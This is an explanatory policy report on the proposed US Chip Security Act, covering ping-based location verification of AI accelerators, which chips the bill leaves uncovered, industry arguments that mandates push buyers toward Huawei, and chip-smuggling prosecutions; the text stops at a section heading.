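# Substitution toward AI chips that carry no governance mechanism

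## What the chip rules cover and what they leave out

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that machine learning requires. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia sells the most. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs these controls and decides on licences. A licence concerns a sale, so the agency has little idea where the chip is a year later. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

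Congress is close to adding a second kind of control through a bill called the Chip Security Act. The bill would require a chip security mechanism for certain advanced chips sold abroad, but not for all AI chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical check that shows whether someone has diverted the chip. The best-known example is location verification, which uses the time a chip takes to return a signed message to estimate its location.

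A cloud company in Malaysia that wants 10,000 accelerators could buy them from Nvidia or from the Chinese company Huawei. Under the proposed rule, the Nvidia chips might have to confirm their location to a server in Singapore several times a day, and an American agency could see the results. The Huawei chips would have no such requirement. The Nvidia chips are faster, and most AI software runs on them without changes. It is uncertain how many buyers would still choose Huawei because of the reporting requirement, rather than price or supply. Some opponents of mandates expect so many buyers to switch that the rule would defeat its own purpose. Some supporters think a rule with gaps is still worth having, while others think it must cover every vendor.

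### Substitution, diversion and leakage

A covered chip is one that a given rule requires to carry a governance mechanism. An uncovered chip can do AI work but lies outside the rule. Substitution means choosing an uncovered chip over a covered one, as when a Malaysian company picks Huawei over Nvidia, and it need not involve deception. Diversion means moving a covered chip to a forbidden place or user, usually by smuggling. For example, a company might order servers for a data centre in Johor and then ship them on to Shenzhen. Leakage is the total computing power that escapes the rule through substitution and diversion.

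A governance mechanism raises the risk for smugglers, so diversion should fall, but it also burdens honest buyers, so substitution may rise. Total leakage, the sum of the two, could therefore rise or fall. In a made-up example, smugglers divert computing power equal to 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips each year, and a mandate cuts that to 300. If honest buyers respond by moving orders equal to 400 H100s to chips the mandate doesn't cover, leakage falls from 1,000 to 700. If they move orders equal to 900, leakage rises to 1,200.

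The sum is crude because it gives a smuggled GPU in a Chinese weapons laboratory the same weight as a Huawei chip in a Malaysian bank. It also doesn't show the link between diversion and substitution. If a Chinese company loses its smuggled supply, it may buy Chinese accelerators instead, and the rise in substitution would then offset part of the fall in diversion.

### How location verification works

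Location verification has become a leading proposal for catching smuggled chips, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, examines its viability, cost and value to enforcers. The version in the Chip Security Act is "ping-based". It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer places a secret signing key inside the chip and keeps the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.
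2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old reply and play it back.
4. The server checks the signature, measures the time that has passed and converts it into a maximum distance.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Because the message travels out and back, a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres away. For example, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

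That figure is an upper limit. Cables take detours, routers queue traffic and the chip needs time to sign, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The southern coast of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is close to 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China. A 25-millisecond reply means the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, either in Hainan or on a congested network in nearby Johor, Malaysia. The server's operator would then repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion varies between tests. Landmarks in several cities narrow the area further.

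A smuggler can add delay to a chip's replies but cannot remove it, so a chip in China cannot pass for one in Singapore by sending its replies through a Singapore relay. The obvious attack is to extract the chip's secret key and run a copy of it near the server. A faster medium would also help the smuggler a little. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 1,500 km. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case the server gets no location data and somebody has to treat the missing reply as a reason to investigate.

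The feasibility of chip tracking is less contested than the chipmakers' trade association has suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical talks that they could do it. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim. It is consistent with public information that Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already hold signing keys, which customers use to check that a chip is genuine.

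Location verification only provides information about where a chip is. A kill switch lets an outside party disable a chip remotely. Under usage licensing, a chip runs normally only while it holds a current signed permit, and it stops or slows down when the permit lapses, so the licensor can end a customer's use by declining to renew, without sending a command. All three share components such as a protected key, trusted firmware and a channel to an outside server. A buyer who accepts location verification may therefore worry that a later firmware update will add one of the other controls, and Nvidia's public objections to built-in controls appeal to that worry.

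### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has changed a good deal since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. That first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was short and strict: within 180 days, every covered chip would need location verification before leaving the country. The fullest recent text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered to the defence bill and which dates from 28 June 2026. Its central duty falls on the Secretary of Commerce, who must require a mechanism that reliably verifies whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that the Secretary names. Location verification is now one option among several:

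- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place the exporter declared;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, with an American company having to show that it controls the operation, repair and disposal of the chips;
- pings through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
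- any other mechanism, or combination, that demonstrates with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only pings need anything to run on the chip itself. The Secretary may also vary the mechanism by region and by company. An American cloud provider with a data centre in Johor might satisfy the rule with paperwork, while a nearby Malaysian-owned competitor might have to accept inspectors or pings. The buyer's choice in the opening example therefore depends heavily on what the Commerce Department decides, and a mild requirement could leave the buyer with little reason to choose other chips.

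A mild version would also catch fewer smugglers. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. An operator with advance notice can move chips before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. She also criticizes the timetable, which has lengthened since 2025.

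| Step | Deadline in the June 2026 text | If the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| The final rule and the requirement itself take effect | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
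| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment, then yearly for three years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Commerce could move faster than these deadlines require. The last step is optional, whereas the 2025 bill required it once the Secretary had found a suitable mechanism.

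The bill covers products in existing US export categories: 3A090 (advanced computing chips), 4A090 (computers that contain them), and some related categories for products that also include encryption. It also covers "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". This catch-all would let Commerce cover a chip designed to fall just under a numerical limit, or one with an unusual architecture that does the same work. But the same definition requires the Secretary to keep revising the list so that it includes only products for data-centre use, which limits the catch-all to that market.

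### Exemptions and the waiver

Several exemptions follow from the definition of a covered chip. It leaves out central processing units, the general-purpose processors at the heart of ordinary computers, and chips whose main job is to route network traffic. It also leaves out chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, which covers gaming cards. A separate part of the text, headed "rules of construction", lists things that the section does not direct the Secretary to do. Among them are:

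- requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a function that stops a chip from working outside an approved area), or one that would meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity;
- mandating location verification that needs physical changes to hardware;
- placing the duty on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips, unless it also designed them;
- applying the section to chips inside the United States.

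The bill says that nothing in the section may "direct" the Secretary to require a kill switch, which is weaker than forbidding one. It also preserves the Secretary's other powers under export-control law. The bill therefore does not order a kill switch, but it gives foreign buyers no assurance that the United States will never require one.

The Act exempts chips on American soil, so it would not put a mechanism on a GPU in Virginia even if a foreign company rents time on it over the internet. A companion bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, covers remote access. Faisal describes it as targeting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China.

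The drafters considered foreign competition. Each year the Secretary must assess how competitive foreign chips are against American ones, but the clause sets no method and does not require the results to be published. The adjacent waiver provision has stricter requirements. The Secretary may waive any requirement of the section after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that the full use of existing export-control powers has not dealt with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rule. Congress must receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver.

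The third finding effectively makes this a waiver for substitution, and it sets an awkward test. The Secretary has to show that foreign uncovered chips are present in sufficient volume and that other powers have failed to deal with them. The text gives no figure for "sufficient", and the volume test counts chips regardless of why buyers chose them. Huawei might sell many accelerators because Nvidia's are scarce or banned in China, and those sales would count as much as sales to buyers avoiding a tracking rule. Only the finding about an undue burden takes cause into account.

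### Why a Huawei chip can meet the definition and escape the duty

The waiver clause contains an odd phrase about foreign covered products that are "not covered by the requirements of this section". To see how a chip can be both, it helps to look at how category 3A090 measures performance. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, where one multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition. The TPP formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets count that pair as two operations. For a chip rated this way, TPP is the advertised speed times the number of bits in each operation. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data do not count.

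A chip falls in the upper tier of 3A090 if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A smaller chip can also qualify if its performance is high enough for its area. The table gives the TPP of three chips, calculated from their makers' figures: the H100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2022; the Ascend 950DT, an accelerator that Huawei announced in September 2025 for release at the end of 2026; and the GeForce RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card.

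| Chip | Peak operations per second | Calculation | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 2 × 494.5 × 16 | 15,824 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion at 8 bits | 2 × 500 × 8 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 330 trillion at 16 bits | 2 × 165 × 16 | 5,280 |

Huawei's chip has a TPP of 8,000, about half the H100's but two-thirds above the 4,800 threshold, so its performance puts it in the category. Its faster 4-bit mode gives the same TPP (2 × 1,000 × 4). However, the Act's duty applies to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, all terms of American export law, and a chip that a Chinese factory supplies to a Chinese data centre has not been exported from the United States. American law does claim some authority over foreign goods made with American technology, though applying it to a Chinese company's domestic sales would take much more than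 a definition that covers the chip.

The RTX 4090 is exempt for a different reason. BIS restricts its sale to China because its TPP is above 4,800, but the Act would not require a mechanism on it because Nvidia sells it for gaming. A Chinese data-centre accelerator can also exceed that threshold, and the Act would not require a mechanism on it either.

TPP is based on a chip's theoretical speed. It leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, all of which affect how much training a cluster delivers. Two chips with equal TPP can perform very differently in practice, and a chip with a TPP of 8,000 won't necessarily do half the work of an H100, which has a TPP of 15,824, on a particular job.

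### The kinds of uncovered chip

Going through the text clause by clause gives the following list.

| Kind of chip | Why the duty does not reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators from foreign vendors who sell outside American jurisdiction | No export, re-export or transfer under US law takes place | Huawei Ascend 950DT in a Chinese data centre |
| Consumer and workstation GPUs | Their makers do not design or market them for data centres | Nvidia RTX 4090 |
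| Older or deliberately slower data-centre chips | They fall below the performance lines of 3A090, unless Commerce uses the catch-all | Nvidia V100 of 2017, with a TPP of about 2,000 |
| Chips already abroad | The duty begins with a new export, re-export or transfer | H100s that stay with the same owner in the same country |
| Chips inside the United States | The Act exempts them | A GPU in Virginia that a foreign customer rents |
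| Photonic and analog designs | They compute with light or continuous electrical signals, so their bit length, and with it their TPP, is open to dispute | Specialised accelerators, mostly from start-ups |
| Central processing units and network chips | The definition excludes them by type | Ordinary server processors |

The uncovered chips are very unequal as substitutes. A company that wants to train a large model gains almost nothing from ordinary server processors, whereas a cluster of Ascends can do the job with some drawbacks. The stock of chips already abroad would be large in the first years after a law passes, but it would age. GPUs in Virginia are uncovered but within reach of American courts and inspectors, so they matter less to a smuggling rule than one would expect from their number. The exclusion of photonic designs and slower data-centre chips is less firm than the rest, because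 Commerce could use the words "functionally equivalent" to bring them in, though the text does not require it to.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Its supporters then hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga's June text was an attempt to do this in the House, but his entry in the list of floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns transfers of missile technology to Australia and Britain. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the House passed its defence bill in July while the measure was stalled in the Senate.

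The Chip Security Act had a better route through the Senate, where the managers of the defence bill put it into their package of agreed changes in mid-July, together with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, called this a big win for the bills' backers but noted that Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in the negotiations. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico, reported that he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. On 4 December, with the final text still unreleased, Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg,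 wrote that Scott's was the final approval needed and that leaders might release the defence package within days.

The details could change again, as they did between March and June. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and for a final rule that includes a duty to report chips whose location nobody can confirm. Under the June text, verification depends on what Commerce recommends in its own report, and the rule "may" include the reporting duty. Without that duty, a smuggler who disconnects a chip from the network faces much less risk.

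Some buyers will face a governance mechanism regardless of what Congress does. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new condition for its neocloud customers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. They will have to run Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program from Nvidia that can help American government auditors keep track of the chips. If the Malaysian company is a neocloud, Nvidia's contract terms may already make it choose between a chip with tracking software and one without.

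## The industry case: mandated mechanisms drive buyers away

Before Nvidia decided to write tracking software into its contracts with foreign neoclouds, its trade associations had for more than a year fought a proposed law that would require something similar. Their main argument is that foreign buyers who suspect the American government can access a chip will look for a different one, and that the United States will then lose the sale and some of the influence that came with it. Nvidia made the security argument against such a requirement in August 2025, and the associations have made most of the commercial argument.

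### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

Nvidia published the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* shortly after China's internet regulator questioned the company about hidden access to its chips. In it, Nvidia rejects calls to build kill switches into GPUs. It also rejects backdoors (hidden access that bypasses the owner's control) and treats the two as one problem.

The security argument starts from defence in depth, the principle that a system should have several safeguards so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. A kill switch has to override the other safeguards, because it would be useless if a smuggler could block it. Anyone who obtains the secret that operates the switch can then stop the chip. If every chip of one model has the same switch, a single theft or design flaw could expose them all. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are used in MRI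 machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in data centres, so the damage could spread well beyond AI companies.

Nvidia cites Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that researchers disclosed in 2018, as a case where governments and industry agreed that the right response to a vulnerability was to remove it. Outside researchers found these flaws even though they were accidental, which also supports the argument. Hardware flaws are hard to repair because a company can send out a software patch but cannot rewire chips that customers already have.

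The risk of a single point of failure is a good argument against kill switches, but customers' chips already have one. Recent Nvidia GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a thief who had the company's signing key and access to a customer's machines could do serious harm today. Customers accept that risk because signed firmware protects them from tampering. A kill switch would add a similar risk without benefiting the customer.

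### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let police decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short data field containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the two halves, decrypt the field and listen.

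Nvidia draws two lessons from Clipper: researchers found basic flaws in it, and the mere existence of government access destroyed users' confidence. The best-known flaw fits the first lesson less well than Nvidia implies, because it let users escape surveillance but gave strangers no new way to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could forge the data field and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. The checksum protecting the field was only 16 bits long, so a computer could find a forgery that passed by trying about 65,000 random values.

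The lesson about confidence is stronger. Clipper was voluntary, and people could choose encryption without a government key. Few private customers bought Clipper phones, and the government dropped the programme after a backlash. Critics also warned that foreign companies would sell products without escrow, and the chip industry now makes a similar argument about Huawei.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, rejects the comparison with Clipper. It argues that Clipper needed new hardware, used a secret encryption algorithm and existed to expose the content of conversations. A location check, it says, can arrive as a software update and measures a delay without revealing what a chip is computing. The Act would also be carried out openly, with companies doing the checking.

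These differences show that location checks do not repeat Clipper's technical design, but they do less to address the concern about trust. Potential buyers did not need to find a flaw in Clipper to avoid it, and a foreign bank might react the same way to any arrangement that serves another country's government.

### From lost trust to lost research money

The Semiconductor Industry Association speaks for companies with 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, according to testimony that Isaacs (2025) gave to the Senate Finance Committee. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, said that members were committed to export controls but could not support "blanket mandates" for unproven on-chip mechanisms. Neuffer warned that rushing to require them could undermine trust in American chips and weaken the drive to export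 American AI technology. Other industry statements fill in the steps between a tracking rule and a weaker industry:

1. **Buyers lose trust.** A law connects American chips to the American government, and some foreign customers conclude that the chips serve two masters.
2. **Sales fall.** Those customers order from somebody else. Their governments may also act, by restricting American chips or by requiring locally controlled equipment.
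3. **Revenue and developers move to rivals.** Programmers write for the chips they have. Most AI software today runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but each large Huawei cluster gives more engineers a reason to make their code work on Huawei's equivalent, and the next buyer then finds it easier to switch.
4. **Research money shrinks.** Foreign sales help to pay for the next generation of chips. With less money the American lead narrows, and more buyers find the alternatives good enough.

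The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, has warned that tracking requirements would reduce sales of American chips. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn predicted that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free", and that American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private. ITI (2025) had already told Congress that tracking would give China a unique opportunity to win market share.

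Many countries have laws about where data may be stored and who may access it. TechNet, another technology trade group, argues that the government of a partner country could demand local control merely because it believed Americans could see into its data centres, even if nobody outside the country ever saw any user data.

In its *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that foreign sales finance research and capital spending, and warned of irreparable harm to global demand. The letter concerns a different bill, which would have put American customers ahead of some foreign ones in the queue for chips.

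None of these statements includes an estimate of how many buyers would leave, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a made-up example, a chip company sells $100 billion a year, half of it abroad, and spends a tenth of its revenue on research. If a mandate cuts its foreign sales by a tenth, revenue falls by $5 billion and the research budget by $500 million, or 5%. The loss would compound over several years. But if the company cannot make enough chips to meet demand, it can sell the ones some buyers reject to other customers and lose almost nothing in the short run. The industry's argument is therefore strongest if chips become plentiful and Chinese alternatives improve.

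Flynn calls allies' existing fears about American technology "unfounded", so ITI is claiming that a mistaken belief would reduce sales, which can certainly happen. If so, American companies have some influence over the outcome, because foreign buyers read what Nvidia and its associations publish, and warnings about government control may frighten them as much as the rule itself.

CAIS Action Fund argues, against the industry, that verification would increase exports because officials could approve sales that they would otherwise block. If officials cannot tell where chips end up, the group argues, they may refuse to license sales to whole regions where smugglers operate, and countries that cannot buy American chips have strong reason to help Chinese suppliers grow. The two sides disagree about what would happen without a mandate. If Malaysian buyers could otherwise buy chips freely, a tracking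 rule can only put them off, but if they would otherwise be refused a licence, a tracked chip is better than none. The Act does not promise easier licences in exchange for tracking, so the gain depends on how later administrations use the information.

The technology industry is also divided on the question. In September 2026 ITI wrote to the armed services committees of both chambers, asking them to remove the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills from the defence bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supports all three bills, was leaving ITI over the letter. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and so has a commercial reason to want them short of chips, just as Nvidia has a commercial reason to sell as many as it can.

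### Which objections apply to a location check

Nvidia's post is about kill switches and backdoors, but people often quote it to argue against location checks. The table separates the two issues, and most of the replies come from CAIS Action Fund.

| Objection | Kill switch | Location check by ping | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker could shut down chips | Applies fully | Does not apply, since the chip only signs and returns a message | The bill does not order a kill switch |
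| New code gives attackers another way in | Applies | Applies, though to a lesser degree | Recent GPUs already have the signing function, and the check would run separately from the customer's work |
| The owner cannot get rid of it | Applies if it is in the hardware | The owner could delete the software, but a missing reply might prompt an investigation | No hardware change is necessary |
| A foreign government gains power over the buyer | It could stop the buyer's work | It could learn roughly where the chips are | Companies would hold the data and report only suspected diversion |
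| Sites without an internet connection cannot comply | Depends on the design | Applies | Such sites could use audits or attestations |
| Nobody has tested it on millions of chips | Applies | Applies | Prototypes work on Nvidia's H100 |

CAIS Action Fund estimates that a ping can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Since each millisecond of delay allows for up to 100 kilometres of distance, that precision requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, and so a landmark server close to the data centre. With more distant servers, the check would reveal little more than the country or region, which a customer already discloses by giving a delivery address. Nvidia's monitoring tools record the power use and temperature of individual GPUs, and this data can reveal more about a company's work than its location does.

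The dispute over the kill switch is harder to settle. CAIS Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the Act merely does not require them, so buyers have no assurance that later rules won't require them.

Representative Bill Foster's record gives buyers some reason to worry about stricter mandates. Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill covering chip tracking and a rule to stop chips from booting without a proper licence. The boot rule is not in the current Act, but Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his plan to introduce stricter legislation next year that would impose usage licensing, requiring a chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

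Flynn raised a related concern in March 2026 about the version of the bill then before the House committee. It mentioned the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is being used for. Flynn argued that even this mention would alarm customers in friendly countries. This objection concerns what the government might add later, since a location check cannot reveal a customer's workload.

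Congress could pass a kill-switch law without ever having required location checks, so everyone who buys an American chip already runs that risk. A tracking rule raises it somewhat, because the government would by then have an enforcement office, a legal basis and a working connection to the chips. How much this should trouble a buyer depends more on politics than on engineering. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and noted that Nvidia sees the whole subject as a matter of overseas customers' trust. Outside the industry, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also questions whether embedded controls would preserve global trust.

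### Nvidia's own location software

In its August 2025 post, Nvidia made an exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user", and four months later it was building one. According to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately. Like the Act's pings, it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching a server, here an Nvidia server.

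Nvidia described the product as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. An open-source program on the customer's machines sends readings to Nvidia's cloud and cannot change how a GPU works. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia could not use the program to switch off GPUs that it found in China, although the data might help show how they got there.

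The service became generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners and tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence runs daily integrity checks, in which the GPU signs a record of its configuration and a remote service compares that record with the expected values. These checks work on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

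The release announcement does not mention measuring location by delay. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines appear as "Unassigned" until the customer places them in a "compute zone", so the location on the dashboard is at least partly a label that the operator chooses. That suits an honest company looking after its own equipment, but a smuggler could label a rack in Shenzhen "Johor" or never install the software. To catch smugglers, Nvidia would have to make the software compulsory and add a delay measurement that the operator could not fake.

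Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia, which the company has not confirmed, suggests that it knows how to do this. He recalled its reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", and he did not ask why it was not already using such tools voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill as Foster does, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

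The industry's public doubts may be compatible with all of this, since a company can believe it could build a location check and still doubt that it would work reliably in thousands of foreign data centres. Trade groups asked Congress in July 2025 for a technical review before any mandate. CAIS Action Fund replies that these groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. A trial on a few large fleets would address both arguments, and Fleet Intelligence would be a natural place to run it.

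Nvidia also argues that smuggling is too small a problem to justify a mandate. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly, but called diversion "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power that China already has. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That figure includes remote use, so it contradicts Nvidia's claim less directly than it seems to. A location check would find nothing wrong with a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet, because the chip is where its paperwork says it is.

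### Why a mandate may put buyers off when a voluntary tool does not

Flynn concedes that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify location. A cloud provider may want to find missing servers or prove to its customers that their data stays in one country. ITI objects to the government's involvement, which could matter to a buyer for several reasons even if the code were identical.

The most obvious difference between an optional program and a mandated one is choice. Customers install an optional program only if they see some benefit, and they can remove it and keep the chip if they dislike it. Under a mandate, a reluctant customer can avoid the program only by buying a different chip, so the rule pushes the customers who care most about avoiding it to consider Huawei.

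Fleet Intelligence gives operators data about their own machines, whereas a mandated check is meant to provide evidence against operators who have moved them. Even an honest company has to consider false alarms. If a network fault makes a chip in Johor reply slowly, or not at all, the company could face questions and a delay to its next order.

Buyers also care about who controls future changes. Nvidia can alter its software, but it has a commercial interest in keeping customers happy. A government agency answers to voters in another country and may tighten the rule during a crisis. Domestic rules may also bar a foreign ministry or national bank from using equipment that reports to another state, and those rules could cover legally required reporting even where they allow an ordinary maintenance tool.

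However, a voluntary tool does not put a buyer beyond the reach of American law, because Nvidia is an American company and a court or agency could demand the data it already holds. A buyer who distrusts the US government enough to reject a location check therefore has grounds to distrust an ordinary Nvidia GPU, and may already have switched to another supplier. A published rule that limits what the government can collect might reassure some customers more than a company's discretion does. An optional tool is acceptable to everyone because anyone can refuse it, which also makes it useless against smugglers.

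The contract terms that Nvidia announced on 30 November require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, even though no law does. These buyers now face most of what the associations warned about, including a compulsory program and a foreign government's interest in its output. If they keep buying Nvidia chips on these terms, it will be harder to argue that the same requirement in a statute would send them to Huawei.

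## The case for mandates that cover only some chips

Supporters of the Chip Security Act accept that it leaves many chips out. They base their case on smuggling, and they can point to court cases as evidence of it. The loss of foreign buyers is still a prediction.

Senator Cotton and Representatives Huizenga and Foster lead the bill in Congress. CAIS Action Fund campaigns for it, as does FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that works on national security. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, proposed software location checks in 2025.

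At least one supporter of a tracking mandate could gain business from it. GeoComply, a location-analytics company with technology on more than 200 million devices, published a paper also titled *The Chip Security Act* (2026) with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme worked as follows:

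1. At the defendants' direction, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers and supplied false papers naming itself as the end user.
2. The manufacturer shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the company.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
4. Before inspections, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse. Two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

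The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Ting-Wei Sun, the broker among the three, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The charges against the other two are unproven, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

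A replica has no signing key, so it could not have answered a ping. The real servers could have answered from China, but too slowly to pass for machines in Southeast Asia. Even so, pings might not have exposed the scheme at once, because the servers were supposedly boxed up in storage, which would have given the smugglers an excuse for the lack of replies.

The defendants built their replicas to defeat on-site audits, which Commerce could still accept as the mechanism under the bill.

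### Other prosecutions

Front companies, false paperwork and a stop in Southeast Asia recur in other cases. Sen. Tom Cotton and Huizenga listed several in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, Sen. Tom Cotton's office, 2026). In one, four men allegedly moved Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and police arrested the ringleader days before he was to become chief technology officer of a cloud company. In another, Singapore's authorities raided more than 20 locations and charged three people with falsifying papers for chips officially bound for Malaysia.

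Prosecutors have brought more cases since the letter. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced B300 chips. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. On 1 October, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, whom they accuse of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million.

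Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That would explain why the company's own checks miss such schemes. It also supports the case for a check on the chip itself, because such a check still works after the chip has changed owners several times.

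### How many chips reach China

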